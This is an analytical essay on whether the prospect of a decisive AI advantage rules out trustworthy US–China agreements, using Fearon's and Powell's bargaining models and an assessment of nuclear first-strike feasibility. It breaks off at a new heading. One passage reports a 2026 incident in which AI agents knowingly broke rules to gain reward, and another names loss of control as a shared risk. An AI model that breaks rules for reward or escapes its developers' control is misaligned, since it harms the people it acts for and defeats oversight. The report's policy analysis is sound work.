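# Whether the Prospect of Decisive AI Advantage Makes International Agreements Unreachable

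## What decisive advantage means and which agreements are in question

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers on AI policy now use it mostly for a scenario in which the United States or China gains such a large lead in AI that no other state can resist it. No state has such an advantage, and it is an open question whether AI could ever provide one.

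If a state became too powerful to resist, nobody could punish it for breaking an agreement, so its rivals may doubt its promises beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote that line and object that it ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. The dispute is hard to judge because "decisive" has several meanings in this literature and "agreement" covers several quite different things.

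### How decisive is decisive

Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, an actor has a decisive advantage if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in an analysis written at the research group Convergence Analysis). The definition does not specify how long the domination lasts. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already described the lasting version, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also includes permanence in the concept, using the phrase "durable advantage".

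Whether a state keeps its promises depends mostly on how long it expects its advantage to last. A state that expects to be supreme for three years and ordinary afterwards still has a reason to keep them, because other states will remember if it doesn't. Only a state that expects its supremacy to be permanent can ignore how they will react. The argument about promises therefore needs the stricter definition of decisive advantage, under which the advantage is permanent.

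That standard is very hard to meet. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures to impose a political outcome. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

Between nuclear powers, the obstacle to decisive advantage is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If both sides have weapons that can survive the other's opening strike, neither can strike first without near-certain devastation in return. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates this restraint on the great powers to the late 1950s. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani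 called nuclear deterrence a key check even on technologically very powerful states. A country whose AI is decades ahead does not hold a decisive advantage in the strict sense if a few dozen surviving warheads could still hit its cities. It would first have to destroy the rival's weapons or chain of command, or shield its own population, which are the main routes Pimpale lists in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

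Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants, and a state with an overwhelming advantage would also lose very little in getting it. The difference matters for agreements because a state that is almost certain to win, but would lose trade or perhaps a city in the process, still has a reason to keep its word.

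The other distinction is between ability and will. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder also plausibly has the political will to use it. That definition suits a catalogue of routes to world domination, but it is a problem when assessing agreements, because rivals want a promise about whether the holder would use its power. Bostrom kept ability and willingness separate, which works better for judging promises.

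### Leads that fall short, leads that end, leads that rivals imagine

Most leads in AI fall short of decisive advantage. A state with better AI may grow faster, bargain harder, and even expect to win a war, though with heavy losses, and its rivals will deal with it much as weaker states have always dealt with stronger ones.

A temporary lead is harder to classify. The usual example is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, according to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Several senior officers wanted a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but Eisenhower recoiled from the number of dead. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, drew comments on whether that monopoly was decisive. One participant argued that the United States could have dominated the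 world by bombing Soviet cities and rebuilding its stockpile before Moscow recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Nobody can settle a counterfactual like this, but the lead did end, as everyone at the time expected. That expectation makes reassurance easier because, as Patell and Guest point out, rivals who believe they will catch up need a promise to hold only until they do.

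Rivals may also fear a lead that does not exist. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which Western aircraft detected by collecting radioactive samples from the air. AI progress leaves no such trace, and both Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, capable models surprised American observers. Rivals can misjudge who controls the technology as well. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's (2025) finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

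A lead that a rival only fears can set off a race or an attack, just as a real one can. But the rival may not be certain of the danger. It may doubt that decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing gives each of these three things a one in two chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight. A promise has to reduce that chance to a tolerable level, which is much easier than overturning a certainty, though one in eight is still alarming when national survival is at stake.

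### Superintelligence and the growth of a small lead

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Delaney argues that whether superintelligence brings world supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capability, rather than on who reaches it first. If the United States got there a week before China and China stayed almost level, the lead would make very little difference.

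People who expect a large gap even though the leading countries are close usually point to automated AI research. Engineers use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems, which then does more of that work and does it better. A laboratory can also run many copies at once. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this loop are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents.

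A hypothetical example shows how the loop could widen a lead. Two countries each make one year's worth of progress per year, and the leader is six months ahead. When the leader's AI reaches a certain level, it takes over the research, and progress becomes ten times faster. The follower reaches the same level six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace, so the gap has grown from half a year's worth of progress to five years' worth. The follower then speeds up too and is still only six months behind, but during those six months the two countries have very different tools.

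In the same example, a speed-up of two instead of ten would only double the gap, and the gap might close overnight if the follower stole the leader's model. Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that, judging by present technology, the rise would take months or years, during which several projects could accelerate together without any pulling far ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took a similar view in the 2014 reading group. He thought very fast change could bring decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but without such fast change he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

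Expert opinion gives the fast version some support. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But that forecast is about technology in general and does not predict how a gap between two particular countries would change. Mateusz notes that the conditions and limits of self-improving AI remain unknown.

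### Promises without an enforcer

Courts can enforce contracts within a country, but no court has the power to compel the strongest states. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common authority rather than chaos. States keep agreements under anarchy largely because they will deal with each other again, and a state that cheats can expect retaliation, worse terms next time, or the loss of allies. Rendall and colleagues describe decisive advantage as a possible passage from anarchy to hierarchy. The new authority would then be one of the parties to the old agreements.

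A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Patell and Guest define credibility by what the adversary believes, and add that in game theory this belief depends on the promise being rational to keep at that point. Sincerity is therefore not enough, because a government may face different temptations or have different people in charge ten years later.

A state can make a promise credible in broadly two ways. It can reveal what it wants, which helps if its rival has mistaken a peaceful government for an aggressive one. Or it can change the options it will face later, so that even an aggressive government would find the promise worth keeping or be unable to break it. Only the second way helps with the harder form of the worry about decisive advantage, which theorists call a commitment problem, because that worry remains even when both sides know each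 other's present intentions perfectly.

### Four things an agreement might ask

An international agreement on AI can be anything from a hotline between governments to a world constitution. It helps to sort these agreements by what they require and when the parties must keep their commitments.

Under an agreement to exchange information about incidents, each side tells the other when an AI system has done something dangerous, or when an alarming event has a technical cause. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A rival that saw only the intrusion in a similar incident might mistake it for a state attack. The parties give up only some secrecy, and a state benefits for as long as the exchange lasts, even if it expects its rival to stop sharing eventually.

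**Rules of conduct** forbid particular uses of AI, whichever state is ahead. The standard example is a rule requiring human control over the launch of nuclear weapons, on which several states have given assurances. A state has its own reasons to follow this rule, since AI systems can miss context that people grasp and an adversary may be able to manipulate them. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless doubt that every nuclear power would comply. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automated launch and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Their doubt is therefore about promises made by lagging states, whereas the argument about decisive advantage is about promises made by the leader.

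**Limits on developing AI** would require the parties to slow down, cap or forgo the most capable systems. This is far more demanding, because each side gives up a possible lead and has to believe that the other has done so too. Patell and Guest, writing about American assurances, say this means believing both that the known systems lack the forbidden abilities and that no unknown systems exist. Checking for unknown systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware to rule out secret data centres. The danger is breakout, a secret or sudden breach that could give one side a decisive advantage before others can respond. But a limit that works prevents any party from becoming too powerful to punish, so the promise has to hold only while both sides can still retaliate.

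Some agreements would settle how a dominant state will treat the others. Under what Patell and Guest call "restraint," the United States would pledge not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy. They concede that this pledge is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will obtain such power. Unlike a limit on AI development, the pledge would have to bind the United States after its rivals had lost the means to enforce it.

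A partial agreement covers some conduct or risks but leaves the division of future power unsettled. Incident exchanges and rules of conduct plainly fit this definition, and so do many limits on development. A settlement of future power may be unreachable even when a partial agreement, such as a crisis hotline, is within reach, so proving that the first is unreachable does not prove that the second is. "Reaching" an agreement can also mean only signing it, and governments can sign a text on which neither would stake its security. The argument concerns agreements that a rival could rely on, so the fact that governments have signed one does not refute it.

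### The questions to answer, in order

Someone judging the argument should first fix which of these agreements it is supposed to rule out, and then ask:

1. Does the conclusion follow if decisive advantage is real, and which assumptions does it need along the way?
2. Could an AI lead actually become decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, and for how long? If the lead would be ordinary or brief, the usual reasons for keeping agreements survive.
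3. How much catastrophic risk do the rivals share? The main candidate is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.
4. What would the leading state lose by breaking its word, even if nobody could punish it?
5. What happens without an agreement? An unreliable treaty may still be better than a race, or than sabotage and attack to stop a rival's programme.
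6. Which partial agreements would work with little trust, and how much of the danger would they remove?
7. How do the answers come out for the United States and China as they stand in 2026?

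## State the argument that no promise survives decisive advantage

In the blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney points out that "by definition" other countries could not meaningfully constrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage, even if it abandoned treaties it had signed. Other governments can work this out in advance. If they let a rival reach superintelligence unchallenged, their sovereignty would depend on its goodwill, and Delaney concludes that they might have a purely self-interested case for going to war first.

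The definition settles less than it seems to. It tells us that nobody could punish the state. Whether the state would break its word is another matter, and so is whether a rival that distrusts a promise would rather fight than live with the distrust. The full argument needs a claim about each:

1. A state may gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and its rivals see this coming while they can still respond.
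2. Once the state has the advantage, no other state can make it pay for breaking an agreement.
3. It will then gain by breaking any promise to leave its rivals alone, and nothing inside the country will stop it.
4. The rivals know this.
5. Therefore the rivals will not rely on the promise (from 1 to 4).
6. The rivals expect to do better by racing or by preventive action than by living at the other state's mercy. (Preventive action means sabotage, attack or other force now, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.)
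7. Therefore they race or attack, although both sides would prefer a deal that was sure to hold (from 5 and 6).
8. Every agreement worth having rests in the end on a promise to leave rivals alone after gaining the advantage.
9. Therefore states cannot reach any agreement on AI on which they could stake their security (from 5 and 8).

People who make the argument stop at different steps. Hendrycks and Khoja's remark that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence is step 5. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) supports that step with the general claim that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Delaney goes on to step 7 but also recommends looking for ways to make commitments credible. Patell and Guest cite *The Manhattan Trap* for the option of not developing superintelligence at all. So neither Delaney nor *The Manhattan Trap*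 ends in step 9, which would make diplomacy pointless. Step 9 needs premise 8, which the other premises don't support.

### Why states that would rather settle still fight

Steps 1 to 7 apply an older theory of war to AI, as Delaney acknowledges. The political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys much of what they are fighting over. In Delaney's example, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If Weakville hands over 80% of the expected spoils, Strongland gets what it could expect to win on average by fighting, and both countries avoid the losses of a war. The bargaining surplus is the total that the two sides save by settling. As long as war causes losses, this surplus exists, so there is some deal that both sides prefer to war.

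Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), found two main reasons why states might still miss that deal. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to hide it or bluff. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning, while Russia's leaders were almost certain of victory. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. Delaney expects the same problem with AI, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what algorithms are running inside it.

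The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails even though both sides prefer it to conflict, because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can stop that side.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too, and that indivisibility is not an obstacle in itself. The argument applies to world supremacy, which cannot be shared and which some people might think is hard to negotiate over for that reason. Suppose two states want a territory that only one can have, and each would win a war for it half the time. They could toss a coin instead. Their chances would be the same and nothing would be destroyed, so both should prefer the coin. But they have no assurance that the loser of the toss will accept the result.

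### A bad peace

In Fearon's account of preventive war, one state is growing stronger and its rival can see it. The rising state would like to promise to keep its demands moderate forever in return for peace today. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, its rival will have to give way, and no third party can hold it to the earlier terms. The declining state therefore has to compare fighting now, at tolerable odds, with whatever peace it will get once the other state is stronger.

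In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" rather than a later attack. Applied to AI, this means that Beijing could fear a decisive American advantage without expecting an invasion. If resistance were hopeless, the United States could dictate terms on Taiwan, on trade or on who governs China without using force.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders thought this might endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might well have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would find Austria giving way and be tempted to ask for more, whatever it had intended when it signed.

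Fearon does not claim that this reasoning produced the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of decline mostly made them more willing to risk a Russian refusal. In his leading case, then, a promise that nobody could trust made war more likely in combination with other causes, which is a weaker result than step 7.

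### Why sincerity does not help

Fearon assumes that states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. The states still cannot trust each other, because the situation will give one of them a reason to renege. He illustrates this with Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. If Iraq had come to dominate the region's oil, one could have predicted higher prices without guessing what Saddam Hussein would later want, because fewer sellers would have been competing.

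Delaney hopes that AI will improve lie detection enough to show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. If Fearon is right, this would help less than it seems, because a lie detector could only establish what a president intends when he signs. Delaney also suggests building an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This fits the problem better because it would limit what the state can do, even if its leaders' intentions change.

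Better information can even make war more likely. Powell describes how British leaders in the 1930s kept making concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and this uncertainty delayed war. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they would give. Similarly, a government that learned more about a rival's AI programme might become more afraid of it, a risk Delaney also mentions.

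A state can sometimes prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice that a state with bad intentions would refuse to make. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when decisive advantage is at stake. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from a few years without being attacked, because it gets to dominate everyone afterward. It will therefore sacrifice at least as much to look harmless, and a rival cannot tell the two apart. Patell and Guest add that a state's aims may change as dominance comes within reach, so even a signal that was true when sent may not stay true.

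The prospect of future dealings doesn't help either if cheating removes the other player from the game. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Neither can enforce peace by threatening to retaliate later, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because the victim of a successful shot can't retaliate. Fearon uses the example to illustrate surprise attacks, where striking first brings a large advantage, but the same reasoning applies to permanent dominance.

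This argument assumes, as Fearon's model does, that every state always prefers a larger share of whatever is in dispute. If a leader had no use for more, and no successor ever would, none of them would be tempted to break the promise, and rivals who could be certain of this would have nothing to fear. "Sincerity does not help" is therefore true of a sincere intention to resist temptation. How strong the temptation will be is a separate question, which premise 3 covers.

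### How large the shift in power must be

States have lived through many shifts in power without fighting, so the argument also needs to specify how large a shift must be before agreements fail. Powell's version of the theory provides that threshold.

Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and from the next period on with probability p + Δ. A war settles the division permanently, and the winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a share d of the value in that period and every later one. Both states have a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that they give to next period's payoff relative to this period's, which is close to 1 for patient states.

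If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p and keeps what the war has left, so it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)

in each period. If it waits, the rising state can buy it off for one period by giving up everything. After that the rising state will accept nothing less than it could win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). The declining state gets the rest:

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

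For a patient state, one generous period hardly counts against all the later ones. It therefore prefers to fight now if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 + Δ)(1 − d) > 1, and this simplifies to Powell's condition:

**Δ(1 − d) > d.**

The left side is the increase in what the rising state could take by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, since d is what the two sides save by not fighting. So the declining state chooses war when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. Powell shows that the same comparison explains several kinds of breakdown, including surprise attacks and coups. The starting balance p has dropped out, so it doesn't matter who was ahead before the shift.

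If the rising state's chance of winning goes up by one half (Δ = 0.5), the condition holds only if war destroys less than a third of the value. This is the largest shift possible between two states that start out equal, because the rising state's chance can only go from one half to certainty. For them, the condition therefore fails whenever war destroys a third or more. For any pair of states, it fails if war destroys more than half, because Δ would have to be greater than 1.

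By this result, the argument seems to fail for nuclear powers, since a nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of everything worth having, but the result depends on how the damage is counted. Fearon treats it as a single loss at the time of the war. In his model, a declining state that is patient enough will fight over any increase in its rival's chances, because a single loss is almost negligible compared with an endless future. Powell criticises this feature in another of Fearon's models and prefers to count the damage as a lasting share of the value. Powell's approach seems more natural for a war that destroys cities and the people in them.

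### What a cheap victory later would add

Another reason not to rely on the reassuring result is that Powell uses the same d for a war today and a war after the shift, which protects the weaker state. Suppose the rising state becomes certain to win, so that p + Δ = 1. It will still settle for 1 − d, because war would destroy the rest, so the weaker state keeps d. For example, if war would destroy 40% of the value, a state with no chance of winning still keeps 40%.

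Decisive advantage would remove that protection. Patell and Guest note that a state which has it could make credible threats at almost no cost, since its opponent would have a vanishingly small chance of winning. To see what difference this makes, give the two wars different costs: d₁ for a war now and d₂ for a war after the shift. This is an illustrative extension of Powell's model, and the numbers below are illustrative too. A patient declining state now prefers to fight when

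**(1 − p)(1 − d₁) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d₂).**

Suppose the two states start out equal (p = 0.5), the rising one becomes certain to win (Δ = 0.5), and a war now destroys 40% of the value (d₁ = 0.4). Fighting now gives the declining state 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| Cost of a later war (d₂) | Declining state's payoff from war now | Its payoff from peace | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | peace |
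| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | prevention |

The shift in power and the destructiveness of a war now are the same in both rows. The rows differ only in how destructive it would be to defeat the declining state later. With these numbers, the declining state switches from peace to preventive war when d₂ falls below 0.3.

The extension also removes the ceiling in Powell's condition. Suppose a war now would destroy 90% of the value. Fighting gives the declining state only 0.05, but it still prefers to fight if conquering it later would destroy less than 0.05 of the value. As d₂ goes to zero, no level of destruction short of total makes peace the better choice. This effect is specific to decisive advantage and does not arise from an ordinary shift in power between states that can devastate each other.

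A few things could stop the result from applying. The declining state has to be fairly patient: with d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.05, its discount factor must be above roughly 0.74, or one period in which the rising state hands over everything will be enough to buy it off. (A government facing the end of its sovereignty may not be in the mood for a last good year.)

The choice of zero matters more. In the model, losing a war and being left with nothing in peace both have a payoff of zero. A government might think losing a nuclear war far worse than subjection, because its people would be dead. If losing counts as −1 instead of 0, war in the example is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the declining state accepts even the peace worth 0.05. The model doesn't show how a given government ranks the two outcomes, and some might think subjection worse, particularly if it meant the end of the regime and its leaders.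 Patell and Guest think an adversary could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking to avoid a threat to its sovereignty.

The declining state can also try to keep d₂ high. Fearon observes that it has its own commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later, however hopelessly, instead of giving in to larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. A nuclear force that was sure to survive and retaliate would provide that commitment. So the argument needs an AI lead that defeats such a force, as well as making the leader richer or better at conventional war.

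### Not using the advantage and not acquiring it

According to Delaney, rivals could accept a foreign superintelligence, and might even welcome it, if its owner could guarantee that it would not turn it into a decisive advantage, or that it would not use that advantage to trample them. Steps 1 to 5 apply directly only to the promise not to use the advantage, which the owner would have to keep after the rivals had lost the power to enforce it.

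The argument does not apply to an agreement not to acquire the advantage, as long as the agreement works, because in Powell's model it keeps Δ at or near zero. The condition for prevention then becomes 0 > d, which is never true. Fearon himself points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too, as a way of reducing their motive for preventive war. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always limit their strength in some such way, and notes that they often do, by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes.

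Such an agreement can also fail, but only through breakout. If every breach were detected in time, the other side could resume its own programme or retaliate, so cheating would gain little. But if a breach could stay hidden until it was too late to respond, the agreement would protect no better than the promise not to use the advantage.

An agreement can be better than war for the declining state even if its rival might break out. In the earlier example, the state gets half the value (0.5) as long as the agreement holds, 0.05 if its rival breaks out and becomes supreme, and 0.3 if it goes to war now. If only the final outcome counts, the agreement is better than war as long as the chance of breakout is below about 44%. If war now would destroy only 10% of the value, fighting is worth 0.45, and the agreement is better only if the chance is below about 11%. These chances cover the whole life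 of the agreement, so even a small risk each year would add up.

The same arithmetic applies to a promise not to use the advantage, with the chance of betrayal in place of the chance of breakout. A state can prefer the deal to war without being certain that either kind of promise will be kept. But betrayal is harder to prevent, because inspectors, spies and satellites can make breakout less likely but can do very little about what a government that no one can punish will choose to do in ten years' time.

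Patell and Guest discuss a case between the two, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States would build very capable AI but make it impossible to use to dominate other countries, for example by removing dangerous capabilities or training the systems to refuse. This would work like an agreement not to acquire the advantage, since the temptation would never arise. They acknowledge that nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and that even a system that refuses might help build a successor that doesn't, or invent something its owners could use for domination.

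Research on nuclear proliferation gives another reason to treat acquisition separately. In the model the shift in power simply happens, whereas a state chooses to build a weapon or a superintelligence. If everyone could observe the programme, a state that expected to be attacked for it would have good reason not to start. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, which summarises work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, concludes that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. In their account, uncertainty about a rival's programme creates the danger, and can do so even if no programme exists. They cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration launched believing in an Iraqi nuclear programme that did not exist.

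If two states could see each other's AI programmes, they might avoid the problem, and the argument about promises would matter less. But AI programmes are hard to see into. Secrecy is also more dangerous than Fearon's model implies, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing could attack even if the rival is keeping its word.

### The premises still to test

Premise 2 is true by the definition of decisive advantage, so it needs no evidence. The others do.

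- **Premise 1, that decisive advantage is possible and visible in advance.** The shift has to be large and fast, because power that moves in small steps may never outrun the bargaining surplus at any one step. It also has to bring the later cost of victory close to zero against a rival with nuclear weapons. Fearon himself doubts that AI could do this: Rendall and colleagues report his view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. Delaney puts the chance that a country alone with superintelligence would gain decisive advantage above 50%. A reader who had studied the same question replied under the post with a figure below 10%.

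- **Premise 3, that the holder would gain by breaking its promise and nothing at home would stop it.** In Powell's model the stronger state takes everything it can get. If it had its own reasons to leave the weaker one more than 0.3, the declining state in the example would no longer prefer war. It is also possible that AI will supply the missing enforcement. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments.

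- **Premise 4, that the rivals believe all this.** Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Another reader of Delaney's post thought that even superintelligence would look to foreign governments like a harmless commercial product for some time. A government that sees no danger will not race or attack because of it, though it may also have little interest in a treaty.

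- **Premise 6, that racing or preventive action is better than peace at the other's mercy.** The model assumes that the declining state can actually start the war it is considering and has a fair chance of winning it. Sabotage might fail, and an attack on a nuclear power might be suicidal. A race also carries a danger that the model leaves out, which is that both sides lose control of the systems they are building, and that would lower the value of racing for everyone.

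- **Premise 8, that every agreement worth having depends on restraint after victory.** This is a claim about all agreements, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample would have to remove a good part of the danger and be something both sides had reason to keep for as long as it mattered.

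## Judge whether an AI lead could be turned into dominance

Delaney names three ways a country that alone had superintelligence might dominate the others. It could outgrow them, invent weapons they cannot counter, or undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pimpale also lists cyberattack and more speculative routes such as nanotechnology.

To work against a nuclear-armed rival, each of these routes has to end the threat of retaliation, because a surviving nuclear force keeps the losses from a later victory (d₂ in the model above) high.

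### Finding every weapon at once

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, whose 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article covers AI and nuclear deterrence, discussed with 80,000 Hours the main ways a country with an AI lead might overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could try to destroy the whole arsenal in one attack (a "splendid first strike"), disable the rival's command networks, or intercept whatever the rival fires back.

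A real attempt would probably combine all three. As Pimpale describes it, the attacker has to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines within minutes, and intercept any missiles it misses. It also has to act before the rival can launch on warning (fire as soon as sensors show an attack coming), and a leader has to be willing to order the attack.

Silos are easy to find, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their crews can launch faster than any others. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out that a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, and so might arrive before the government under attack has decided what to do.

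Submarines are much harder to find. Radar barely works under water, so searchers mostly have to listen for very quiet vessels in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint traces from sonar, instruments that pick up the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. These could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather.

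Satellites would detect a submarine only occasionally, so Pimpale thinks the searcher would also need underwater drones to follow it. Most of today's drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and some would have to work in waters the rival controls. The rival's countermeasures are cheaper. It can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Fearon repeats a suggestion that Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no anti-submarine force could reach them.

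The United States has had an advantage of this kind before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, this ability never came close to making a splendid first strike possible.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and finding these is a more promising use of AI. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and photographs of the Chinese launchers are easy to find because Beijing parades them. A system trained on this material could greatly reduce the area to search and the number of warheads needed to cover it.

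The trucks' crews have simple countermeasures: netting over the roads, decoy vehicles, higher speeds, and moving only at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can see through darkness and cloud, so moving under their cover may stop working, but a good decoy could still fool the satellites. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

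### Cutting the orders and stopping the missiles

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might try to stop its rival from ordering their use. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to make a difference here through cyberattacks, but that these would mainly delay the response while the attacker hunts for launchers.

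Fearon also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain orders to fire back.

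Missile defence would have to intercept whatever survived. The defender has less than half an hour to track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from decoys, which cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

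A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Fearon asks why states could not smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, given the volume of drugs that gets through. He admits that smuggling would not work against an AI able to catch every smuggler.

### How many survivors are too many

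An illustration made for this text shows how close to perfect such an attack would have to be. Suppose the rival has 400 warheads, each with the same independent chance of surviving the first strike. The last column adds a missile defence that stops nine in ten surviving warheads.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Chance that none get past the defence |
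|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | practically zero | 2% |
| 99% | 4 | 2% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% | 96% |

Even a strike that destroys 99% of the arsenal would almost certainly leave some warheads to retaliate with. Adding the defence greatly reduces the risk, but there is still a one in three chance that at least one warhead gets through.

Warheads tend to survive or be destroyed in groups, because one submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. If the attacker misses one fully loaded submarine, the same defence lets through 20 warheads on average, and even a defence that stops 99% lets through two. Grouping warheads on a few platforms makes the attacker more likely to eliminate them all than the table suggests, but it also makes missing a single platform far worse for the attacker.

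The attacker also would not know which row of the table described its situation. Nobody can rehearse a strike on every foreign submarine, or test malware on a rival's nuclear command network, without seeming to start a war. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test.

Strategists disagree about whether destroying most of an enemy's arsenal would be good enough. Most academics think destroying 90% of it is little better than destroying none, because the remainder would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took this view might attack without being nearly certain of complete success. But the argument depends on winning with almost no losses, and losing even two cities is far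 from that.

### If AI made weapons much cheaper

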